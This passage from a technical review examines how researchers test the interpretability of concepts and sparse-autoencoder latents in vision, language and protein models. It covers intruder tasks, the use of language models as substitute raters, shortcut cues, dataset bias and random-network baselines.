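The average also depends on which latents researchers sample. Some are active on many patches and others on very few. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they activate gives more weight to the concepts that users will see most often. Sampling them all with equal probability better represents the whole dictionary, including rare concepts that may be harder to interpret.

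Ratings are also harder to interpret than intruder scores because they have no correct answers and no chance level. A worker who rates everything 4 produces a good average without looking at the images. Researchers can detect this by including random groups of images, or pairs of unrelated concepts, and checking whether workers rate them lower.

### Concepts or items?

The table compares the studies. The corrected scores from the HU-MCD study are approximate.

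| Study and concepts | Task and options | Chance level | Source of wrong options | Raters | Amount tested | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues: ACE | Intruder, 6 | 17% | Outside the concept | 30 | 15 concepts | 99% | 0.99 |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Intruder, 5 | 20% | Usually the same neuron | 8 | 4 items | 100% | 1.00 |
| *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors* | Intruder, 5 | 20% | Another concept | 30 | 10 items | 88% | 0.85 |
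| Fel and colleagues: CRAFT concepts | Intruder, 5 | 20% | Same class | 36 experts; 37 lay | 15 items per person | 70.2%; 61.1% | 0.63; 0.51 |
| Fel and colleagues: CRAFT sub-concepts | Intruder, 5 | 20% | Same class | 36 experts; 37 lay | 15 items per person | 74.8%; 67.0% | 0.69; 0.59 |
| *Towards Better Generalization*: LCBM and BotCL | Intruder, 5 plus "None" | 20% | Outside the concept | 72 | 9 questions per model, over three tasks | LCBM up to 25 points higher | – |
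| Grobrügge and colleagues: HU-MCD | Matching, 5 | 20% | Same class | 41 | 5 items per person | 70.2% | 0.63 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues: ACE | Matching, 5 | 20% | Same class | 41 | 5 items per person | 42.9% | 0.29 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues: MCD | Matching, 5 | 20% | Same class | 41 | 5 items per person | 31.2% | 0.14 |
| Bianchi and colleagues: ABC | Matching, 3 | 33% | Same class | 216 | 20 items | 94.9% | 0.92 |
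| Bianchi and colleagues: CRAFT | Matching, 3 | 33% | Same class | 216 | 20 items | 69.3% | 0.54 |
| *CFM* | Rating, 1 to 5 | None | None | 5 per latent | About 1,000 latents | No accuracy score | – |

ACE's corrected score was 0.99 in 2019 and 0.29 in 2025. The algorithm was the same, but the classes and raters differed. Such a large drop probably comes mainly from the test items, since raters in 2019 only had to spot an outsider, while those in 2025 had to distinguish five concepts of one class. CRAFT's scores are much closer together, at 0.51 to 0.63 in the intruder test and 0.54 in the matching task. In both CRAFT tests, the wrong options came from the same class.

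Comparing methods within one study removes some of these differences, since the raters and the rules are the same. But the wrong options still come from the method being tested. If a method returns several versions of the same concept, its items will be harder, even if every concept is coherent.

This effect can be large. Grobrügge and colleagues kept up to ten concepts per class and picked five at random for each question. Suppose five of the ten concepts show wheels and the other five show windows. A rater who sees a wheel can rule out the windows but must guess among the wheels, and will be right only 40% of the time on average, which is close to ACE's 42.9%. An intruder test is less sensitive to such duplicates because each item uses only one other concept. In this example, four of the nine possible intruder concepts would also show wheels, so a rater choosing among five images would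 be right about 64% of the time.

To separate coherence from overlap, researchers could test each concept with two kinds of items, one with wrong options from an unrelated class and one with wrong options from the same class. Raters would do well on the first kind and badly on the second if the concept is coherent but has near duplicates, and badly on both if it is incoherent. To compare methods fairly, the unrelated images should come from a shared collection and be cropped or masked like each method's own examples, so that raters can't identify them by their shape.

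## What have the tests found in language models, and can a language model replace the raters?

In the main tests on language, people found 65% to 81% of the intruders for each study's most coherent set of concepts. Language models can do the same task much more cheaply, and they rank concepts in roughly the same order as people. However, they can score lower than people, and a model may find the intruder by a cue that has little to do with what the researchers want to test.

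### Word vectors

Researchers used word intrusion on word vectors before testing the latents of language models. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar lists. In GloVe and word2vec, two widely used collections, each list has 300 numbers. People can rarely find a meaning in a single position. For example, the top words for one GloVe position included "robes", "aviation" and "dioceses".

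Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained a sparse autoencoder that turned each vector into 1,000 numbers, most of them zero. The top words for one of the 1,000 positions were "wireless", "telephone", "cellular", "cable" and "broadband". The researchers sampled 300 positions and showed workers the top four words for each, plus an intruder. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one answer at random.

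Workers found 23% of the intruders for the original GloVe vectors and 26% for the original word2vec vectors, hardly more than the 20% expected from guessing. They found 68% and 75% for the new vectors, and 28% and 42% for sparse vectors made with an earlier method. These figures come from majority votes, which raise the score of a coherent concept, so they are not directly comparable with averages over individual raters. If each worker is right 60% of the time and the wrong answers are evenly spread, the majority answer is right about 72% of the time.

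For the original GloVe vectors, all three workers chose the same word in 22% of the questions, compared with the 4% expected from independent guessing. Yet they were barely better than chance at finding the intruder, so they must often have agreed on one of the position's own words, as the raters did with "taxis". High agreement between raters is evidence of coherence only if they also agree on the right answer.

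### Concepts in text classifiers

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* introduces ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts of its own. During training, GPT-4o summarises what a concept's top-activating examples have in common, and GPT-4o-mini uses the summary to mark the relevant words in other passages. Further training brings the classifier's activations closer to these marks, so that it learns concepts a language model can describe.

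The researchers compared ECO-Concept with three other methods on seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles and scientific citations. They recruited 42 people through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each item had four highlighted passages, one of them an intruder, and three people answered it. With 20 concepts per method, each method's accuracy on a dataset is based on 60 answers. The table shows each method's range of accuracy across the datasets, its average, and its average corrected for guessing.

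| Method | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 70% | 90% | 81% | 0.74 |
| Cockatiel | 63% | 85% | 73% | 0.64 |
| Concept-Shap | 43% | 85% | 59% | 0.45 |
| ProtoTEx | 35% | 75% | 57% | 0.43 |

ECO-Concept had the highest accuracy on every dataset. Its lead over Cockatiel was one answer out of 60 on two datasets and at most eight on the others, so none of these differences is convincing by itself. Its lead on all seven datasets is better evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, one of them would lead on all seven only about one time in 64.

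The researchers also measured the share of concepts in which a language model found a clear meaning. On average, the four methods ranked in the same order on this measure as on the human intruder test. The two measures agreed less well on individual datasets, with a correlation of about 0.49 across the 28 combinations of method and dataset. For ProtoTEx on film reviews, the model found a clear meaning in only 25% of the concepts, but people found 68% of the intruders.

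A language model's ratings are also a biased measure here, because ECO-Concept was trained to get good ratings from one. The human test is more independent, but it did not include a version of ECO-Concept trained without the language model's feedback, so we can't tell how much of ECO-Concept's lead came from that feedback.

Participants also rated each concept from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. ECO-Concept again came first on every dataset. For these ratings, participants saw three examples with a machine-written summary, and a well-phrased summary can make a vague concept seem clearer. In a separate check, people gave ECO-Concept's summaries average agreement scores between 4.14 and 4.63 out of 5. This shows that people found the summaries acceptable, but not that they would have written the same ones.

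### Testing a latent without an explanation

Most tests of sparse autoencoders for language models depend on a written explanation. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes the pattern in one sentence. A second model uses this sentence to predict the latent's activity in new passages. In a version called detection, it predicts whether a passage activates the latent. In another, called fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent is active on tokens highlighted in the passage.

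Paulo and Belrose object that a low score from this procedure is ambiguous. It may mean that the latent has no clear pattern, that the first model described the pattern badly, or that the second model misapplied a good description. The score can also change when researchers reword a prompt, although the latent is the same. An intruder test avoids these problems because raters work directly from the passages.

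Their 56 latents came from sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. The researchers served as the raters and found 65% of the intruders on average. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for about one in seven.

These shares are rough because the researchers answered only 10 to 20 items for most latents. With 15 items, the score of a latent whose true accuracy is 65% has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so some latents will have scored above 80% or below 30% by luck. The average over all 56 latents is more reliable, with a standard error of about 4 points if true accuracies vary by 25 to 30 points between latents.

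Both raters had designed the test and knew the field. In the test of CRAFT on images, experts scored nine points higher than lay raters, so people without this background might find fewer than 65% of the intruders. The raters also saw several items about the same latent, so a rater who worked out from one item that a latent responds to apostrophes could use this in later items. The researchers mixed the latents to reduce this effect, but this cannot remove it entirely.

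### Do the highlights give the intruder away?

Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens in the intruder, so when a latent is active on several neighbouring tokens, the layout of the highlights can reveal which example is the intruder.

Suppose a latent is active on three neighbouring tokens in each passage. Three tokens chosen at random from a 32-token passage will be next to one another only 0.6% of the time, so a rater who picks the passage with scattered highlights will almost always be right, even without reading the text. With two neighbouring tokens, the random highlights will be adjacent 6% of the time, and this strategy still works very well.

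The layout may have raised the scores of some latents, especially as the raters knew how they had placed the highlights, but it can't have revealed every intruder, since the raters missed 35% of them. To estimate the effect, researchers could measure how often a simple program finds the intruder from the positions of the highlights alone, as Jedryszek and Crook did for proteins. Their solution, copying the intruder's highlights from a genuine example, would also work for text.

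### Intruders from another decile

Paulo and Belrose also had Llama 3.1 70B judge the variant in which the intruder activates the same latent but comes from a different decile. If a latent stood for something either present or absent, accuracy would stay near 20%. If it represented a matter of degree, such as how angry a passage sounds, neighbouring deciles would be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. Whether the intruder activated the latent more or less strongly than the other passages should also make little difference.

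The results fit neither prediction. The model found 51% of the intruders when the intruder was a weak passage among strong ones, but only about 13% when it was a strong passage among weak ones, which is worse than guessing.

One possible explanation is that weak examples have less in common. A weak passage stands out among four strong examples because they share a clear pattern. Four weak examples may share no clear pattern, so the strong passage may look like the most typical of the five, and a judge looking for the odd one out would then choose a weak passage instead. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents are not simple yes-or-no features with a single meaning. The variant had no human raters, so we don't know whether people would make the same choices.

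But the weak examples still have some meaning. In the ordinary test, accuracy was lower in the weak deciles but well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75% in every decile.

### Comparing people with language models

A sparse autoencoder can have many thousands of latents, too many for people to test. Paulo and Belrose regard scores from a language model as valid only if they correlate strongly with human scores. To check the correlation, they gave several models items for the same 56 latents. The table compares the models' scores, and scores from three other automated methods, with human accuracy in the intruder test.

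| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Intruder test, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing, with a written explanation | 0.69 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Detection, with a written explanation | 0.50 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.48 |

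For Claude, the correlation between rankings was 0.85. Four of the five models matched human intruder scores better than the methods that use explanations did, partly because the models did the same task as the people. Fuzzing and detection may still be good measures of something else.

The last method in the table uses a small program instead of a large language model. The program turns each passage into a vector and checks whether passages that activate the latent have similar vectors. It is fast, but it represents each passage as a whole and probably makes little use of the highlights. If a latent responds to apostrophes in texts on every subject, the passages would have little else in common, so their vectors might not be similar.

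Luck also limits these correlations, because people answered only about 15 items per latent and each model answered 100. If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a model with the same true accuracies as people would have a correlation of only about 0.91 with them. Claude's 0.84 is therefore close to the highest value this experiment could have produced.

The human benchmark is less certain. On 40 latents, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.77 to 0.93 for the correlation between the researchers and 0.48 to 0.82 for the lower of Claude's two. Claude may therefore agree with people nearly as well as they agree with each other, or much less.

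Each researcher answered only three to five items per latent in this comparison. If two equally good raters answered different sets of four items per latent, chance would limit the expected correlation to about 0.6. The correlation of 0.87 therefore suggests that the two researchers answered the same items and found the same ones difficult. If so, the correlation partly measures agreement about those particular items and may not show how well their scores would match on new items for the same latents.

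### Why a high correlation doesn't mean equal scores

A correlation shows whether two raters put latents in a similar order and whether the differences between latents are proportional. It doesn't measure whether one rater scores higher overall. Suppose people score 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% on five latents, and a model scores 15 points lower on each. The correlation is 1, but if a latent needs 50% to count as interpretable, three pass with human raters and only two with the model.

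Llama 3.1 8B, an extreme example, found only 27% of the intruders, or 0.09 after correction for guessing, compared with 0.56 for people. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores, but a researcher who relied on them would conclude that almost nothing in the autoencoder was interpretable.

Claude also tended to score latents lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news, since it suggests that the model was not finding complicated patterns that people can't see. But the gap may have more to do with the test than with the latents. The model received each item in a fresh context, so it could not learn about a latent from earlier items, as people could. People may also have made better use of the highlights' layout.

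To compare levels as well as order, researchers can calculate Lin's concordance coefficient:

ρ꜀ = 2r s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²).

Here r is the correlation, m₁ and m₂ are the two raters' average scores, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. If the correlation is 0.84, both standard deviations are 25 points and the averages are equal, the coefficient is 0.84. If one rater scores 15 points lower on average, it falls to 0.71.

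A model with a known bias can still save a lot of human work. Researchers can score every latent with the model, have people score a random sample, and add the sample's average difference (human score minus model score) to the model's overall average. The uncertainty depends on how much this difference varies between latents. With a correlation of 0.84 and equal standard deviations of 25 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points. People scoring 56 latents would then estimate the average as precisely as people scoring 175 without the model.

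This correction works only for latents like those in the sample. If the model underestimates punctuation latents more than subject latents, its scores will be unfairly low for an autoencoder with many punctuation latents. A researcher comparing two autoencoders therefore needs human scores for both.

### Comparisons with newer models

Two 2026 studies compared newer models with people on tasks that depend on written explanations. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a way to train sparse autoencoders, had three people repeat GPT-5-mini's work on 30 latents. Each person made 450 predictions about whether a latent would be active. The model's predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74.

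These two figures are compatible because, if nearly all latents have high scores, a few mismatched predictions can change the latents' ranking without much affecting the overall match rate. The match rate supports using the model to estimate an average, but the correlation matters more to a researcher who wants to pick out the best or worst latents.

*From Input to Output* (2026) tests an AI agent that proposes what activates a latent and how the latent affects the network's output. Two people checked 40 latents, and their rankings had correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automated system's. The system agreed with them on whether a latent passed in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases, at least as often as they agreed with each other (92.5%).

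The choice of model still affected the results. The researchers first used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, then repeated the judging with GPT-5.6 Sol on 250 latents. The two models gave the same pass-or-fail result in 87.1% of cases for one score and 80.4% for another. Researchers who use a pass mark should therefore name the model and keep it the same throughout a comparison.

### Evidence from topic models

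Researchers who study topic models replaced raters with programs long before large language models were available. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, automated word intrusion. According to *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), their program learned to pick out the intruder from statistics on how often the words occur together. It used measures such as normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which for two words is

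NPMI = log[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁)P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂).

P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that both words occur in the same short stretch of text, and P(w₁) and P(w₂) are the probabilities that each word occurs in such a stretch. NPMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if each word occurs in 1% of stretches and both occur in 0.5%, NPMI is 0.74. Researchers also use NPMI directly as a coherence score, by adding or averaging the values for all pairs of a topic's top words.

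Lau and colleagues found that some automated scores correlated with human ones, particularly when averaged over all the topics in a model. Averaging helps because the program's errors on individual topics partly cancel out. Many researchers took this as a reason to stop using raters. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed more coherent topics, and none had asked people to judge coherence.

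The 2014 results came from older kinds of topic model, and neural models can have much higher NPMI scores than any in the original comparison. One older model produced a topic with the words "station", "line", "bridge", "railway" and "trains", which scored 0.274. A neural model produced "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", which scored 0.456. Both topics are coherent, but most readers would probably find the first easier to understand. The second scored higher because specialised words appear almost exclusively together. When the researchers tested the models with people, one model was best by the automated scores, but there was no winner by human judgements.

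*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* found an even clearer conflict in topics from articles on the philosophy of science. Five philosophy students answered 330 word intrusion items for topics from six methods. Top2Vec had the highest automated coherence score, but the students found only 69% of the intruders in its topics, the lowest share for any method. BERTopic had the second-lowest automated score, but the students found 90% of the intruders in its topics, the highest share.

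How difficult the intruders were explains little of this. Students were slightly less accurate when the intruder was close in meaning to the other words, but the correlation was only −0.145, and adjusting for it did not change the order of the methods. The study's automated score was based on which words occur together. A language model may do better because it can also use what the words mean.

In 2023, Stammbach and colleagues proposed using large language models for topic rating and word intrusion. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a new topic model, followed their procedure with GPT-4. GPT-4 rated topics from 1 to 3 and looked for intruders in 20 topics per method, with three rounds of testing. The results favoured the new topic model on both tasks.

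Unlike a word-counting program, a language model has probably learned what "basidia" means and can find the intruder in a topic that many people would not understand. It may therefore overestimate how coherent specialised topics are to ordinary readers, whereas Claude underestimated the coherence of SmolLM2's latents, so researchers can't assume that a correction from one domain will apply in another.

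### A language model as judge of proteins

In some domains, a language model is the only practical rater. In Jedryszek and Crook's study of the protein model Boltz-1, each example was a stretch of 33 amino acids, the units that make up a protein. A lay rater would see only strings of letters, and few experts have time to answer thousands of such questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 5,640 items about 141 latents for $28.76. At that rate, testing all 2,048 latents in the autoencoder would cost about $420. The judge also received each protein's name and up to five database notes about nearby parts of the chain.

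Because they had no human scores for comparison, the researchers tested the judge on latents with known answers. Twenty latents reliably detected a single kind of amino acid, which should make the intruder easy to find. The judge's accuracy on them was 17%, no better than guessing. The researchers traced the failure to their 16-token limit on the judge's answers. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97%. Without this check, they could have concluded that the latents were meaningless. They also tested the judge on sets of five unrelated stretches, in which there was nothing to find, and accuracy stayed at chance.

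Even with the longer answers, the judge seems to have relied simply on which amino acids were highlighted. Over all 141 latents, it found 34.3% of the intruders, while a rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found 36.3%. Of the 17 latents that reached 50% accuracy with the judge, 16 also did so with the rule. The researchers probably encouraged this by instructing the judge to consider the kind of amino acid first.

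In 150 items, the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other stretches, so the judge could not use it as a simple cue. The judge found 15% of these intruders, no better than guessing, compared with 35% in the other items for the same latents.

Many of the latents respond to more than the kind of amino acid. The researchers had a language model describe each of the 17 latents that passed, then compared the descriptions with biological databases. In 11 of the 16 cases they could test, the latent preferred the context named in its description. One latent was strongly active only on histidine, an amino acid, and about half the time the histidine was part of a particular three-part sequence important in some enzymes. Strong activity was 114 times as common on those histidines as on histidines in general. This latent passed the intruder test, but the judge could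 have found the intruders just by noticing that the other stretches all had histidine highlighted. Another latent, which preferred sites where proteins bind zinc, failed the test with an accuracy of 42%.

Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acid highlighted as in the other examples, to test whether a judge recognises the context. In text, the equivalent would be highlighting the same word in a different sense. If a latent is active on "bank" only in passages about money, the intruder should be a passage about a river with "bank" highlighted. If a random word such as "the" were highlighted instead, a person or a language model could find the intruder without noticing that the other passages are about money.

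## Can raters pass without grasping what the network responds to?

Raters can pass both tests without knowing what a network responds to. An item may contain a cue that gives the answer away, as the highlighted amino acids did for the language model that judged proteins. The examples can also mislead careful raters, because researchers usually take them from the strongest activations in a single dataset.

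### Shortcuts in the item

Raters can find an easy intruder by its colour, subject or style without noticing what the other examples share. For example, if a concept responds to curved metal edges and its five top-activating images all show cars, raters will spot a dog as the intruder by recognising the cars.

Researchers have measured the effect of such shortcuts in two-alternative forced choice, a related task in which raters pick which of two examples activates a neuron or latent. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced it for image networks in 2021. Raters see some images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. A rater who guesses has a 50% chance of being correct. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task to compare nine vision models, testing 80 units from each, and concluded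 that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that raters can solve this task by elimination. In their example, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron does not detect corn, so raters can rule out a new image of corn even if they don't know what the strongly activating images have in common.

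To measure this effect, the researchers repeated the task with uninformative images instead of the strongly activating ones. They ranked 50,000 images by activation and used images from around the 25,000th place. If raters had relied on understanding what activates the neuron, their accuracy would have fallen to 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and for ViT-B/32, 46 were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results were significantly above chance.

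In the 2023 study, raters scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues argue that the ranking reverses after subtracting each model's baseline, because ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. If we correct for guessing using each baseline as the chance level, both models score about 0.57. Once the baselines are taken into account, the scores are not evidence that either model is more interpretable.

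Researchers could run a similar control for intruder tests. In the car example, they would keep the dog as the intruder and replace the other images with cars that barely activate the concept. If raters still found the dog, they could have passed the original item by recognising cars. To prevent this, researchers can make the intruder a car too, with similar colours and in the same style of image.

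### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues also designed two tasks without a wrong option to eliminate. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square patches and process them together. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for use in many tasks.

For each latent, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where it was active, and an artificial image generated to activate it. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. In the other, they described the latent in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers selected latents that mattered for the models' predictions and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

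To score a click, they calculated p, the share of the image's pixels with an activation no higher than at the clicked point. They also calculated p_μ, the corresponding share for the image's average activation. The score is

s = 0.5 p / p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise.

A click on the most active point scores 1, and a click on a point with average activation scores 0.5. The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ. If a latent is active only in a small region, p_μ might be 0.7 and random clicks would average 0.40, so the scale is somewhat stricter for such latents.

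The table shows the median click score as a percentage, the average similarity between different people's descriptions, and their confidence.

| Model | Type | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
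| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and agreement. Asking people whether they understand a concept is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

The researchers also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. Interpretability scores correlated negatively with performance in both classification and segmentation, from −0.48 to −0.77, and even the strongest correlation was not significant (p = 0.072). The study could easily have missed a real trade-off. The clearest relationship it found was that models scored higher when their latents were active in small regions of the image, with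 a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks.

Clicking may also have a shortcut. If a latent is active on the main object, such as a bird, someone who always clicks on the main object will do well without studying the examples. This shortcut would favour models whose latents are mostly active on main objects. Researchers could estimate the effect by asking some participants to click without seeing any examples.

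### Examples from one dataset

A rater can understand every example in an item and still be wrong about the neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a language model that represents a sentence with 768 numbers in its final layer. The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed by source. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Raters who saw only the Quora questions would probably have found any intruder and agreed on a name such as "song meanings".

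The researchers tested how common this was by showing annotators sets of ten sentences from four text collections. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Two annotators judged each set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
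| Top activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since annotators seldom agreed on one in random sentences. But they changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random mixtures of neurons were also as easy to interpret as single neurons, so finding a pattern did not show that a neuron was special.

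Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a subject, even if the direction does not represent that subject.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In each collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance alone would produce a share close to zero.

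Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, but pooling the datasets may not be enough. When they compared the top ten activations from two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one collection. It is safer to take examples from each collection separately and combine them in the same item. If raters can find the intruder among a Quora question, a Wikipedia passage and two lines from novels, the pattern is not limited to one kind of text.

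*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the warning about dataset bias and notes that top-activating examples provide only correlational explanations. A neuron whose top examples are all questions about songs may respond to the songs, the quotation marks around their titles, or the wording of the questions.

### Weaker examples

A latent's top-activating examples can also be atypical of it. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, people spotted the intruder more often among strongly activating passages than among weakly activating ones, so a name based on the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

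Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by recalculating their automated scores on random fragments of text. They regard this as the true test if the sample is large enough. But a sparse latent is inactive on most random fragments, so a small sample contains few activations to predict and may make a good explanation look worse than it is.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more balanced procedure. Two language models write explanations from up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Each model then tests the other's explanations on different articles, with up to 50 activating examples from across the range and 50 random inactive ones. In a harder version, the inactive examples activate a similar latent, so overly broad explanations produce false alarms. The same selection of examples would work with human raters,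 who could name a latent from one set and apply the name to another.

### Coherent groups from untrained networks

Even examples from the whole activation range may form a coherent group for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. If someone sorted a million photographs by how much blue they contain, the top of the list would be full of skies and seas. Raters would find most intruders and might agree on the name "sky", although the sorting rule measures only colour.

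In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested how much of this structure people can see in an untrained network. They compared versions of the same 11-layer image network, using 50 channels from the last layer of each. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in an image. From a million photographs, they collected the 48 that activated each channel most and the 48 that activated it least.

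In each trial, participants saw a target group of 24 images from one end of the channel's range. They then saw two other groups, one from the same end and one from the opposite end, and chose which the target resembled. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a trial in which one option was identical to the target, which left 33 to 38 participants per network.

| Network | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
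|---|---|---|
| Trained on one million labelled images | 96% | 0.92 |
| Trained on 10,000 images without labels | 87% | 0.74 |
| Trained without labels in the last layer only | 60% | 0.20 |
| Untrained | 68% | 0.36 |

This network had learned nothing, yet participants reached an accuracy of 68%, which would usually count as evidence that a network has learned something people can recognise. Its fixed filters still detect edges, and random combinations of their outputs probably preserve differences in colour, brightness and texture. The task also exaggerates these differences by comparing opposite extremes. If one group is mostly dark and the other mostly bright, participants can match the target without noticing anything more specific.

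Training still made a large difference. If accuracy varied between channels with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 19-point gap between 68% and 87% would have a standard error of 5 points, so the choice of channels is unlikely to explain it. We can isolate the effect of training by using 68% instead of 50% as the baseline when correcting for guessing. The score then falls from 0.74 to 0.59 for the network trained without labels, and from 0.92 to 0.88 for the network trained on labelled images.

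The 2019 test of ACE compared its concepts with human-labelled ones but not with groups of patches from an untrained network. Many patches of tyre or sky look alike in colour and texture, so some of an untrained network's groups might also have passed.

### Random language models and random dictionaries

Automated tests of language models have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the parameters of several trained language models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original and random models. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated each latent.

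The trained and random versions of the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had similar scores. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the activations had no stable relationship with the text. Scores then fell to near chance.

The difference between the random models and the control suggests why the random models did well. A random network still produces related activations each time the same token occurs, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that token. To measure how specific a latent was, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activations over tokens,

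H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top-activating examples. Entropy is zero if the latent responds to one token and increases as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the random models it tended to be low. In the trained models it increased in later layers, where latents are more likely to represent something abstract.

A rater who describes one of the random model's latents as "the word 'bank'" may be right about what activates it, but it would be wrong to take the high score as evidence that the model has learned something about banks. Comparing entropy as well as interpretability scores helps to avoid this error. Low entropy does not make a latent unimportant, though, because trained models also need to represent individual words.

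Trained and random models were not always similar. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between them in smaller models, and they cite earlier work in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. These comparisons don't show how human raters would do on the latents of a large random language model, so an intruder test on such latents would be worthwhile.

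Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary vectors at random values, in another they let each vector move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher, and in a third they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. They report an automated interpretability score of 0.87 for these baselines, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

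This is a warning about the metric, but the baselines are less random than they sound. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. In the first two versions, the autoencoder could also learn which inputs activate each latent, which affects the examples raters see. The version with fixed input weights is the closest equivalent to an untrained network.

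### Names that do not predict activations

Raters can also agree on a reasonable name for a latent without being able to say when it will be active. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two latents from a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs. One responded to tree branches and the other to water.

For each latent, participants saw five top-activating images, each divided into a grid of 16 patches. Each patch had a score of 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation. After describing the concept, participants predicted the scores for ten new images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

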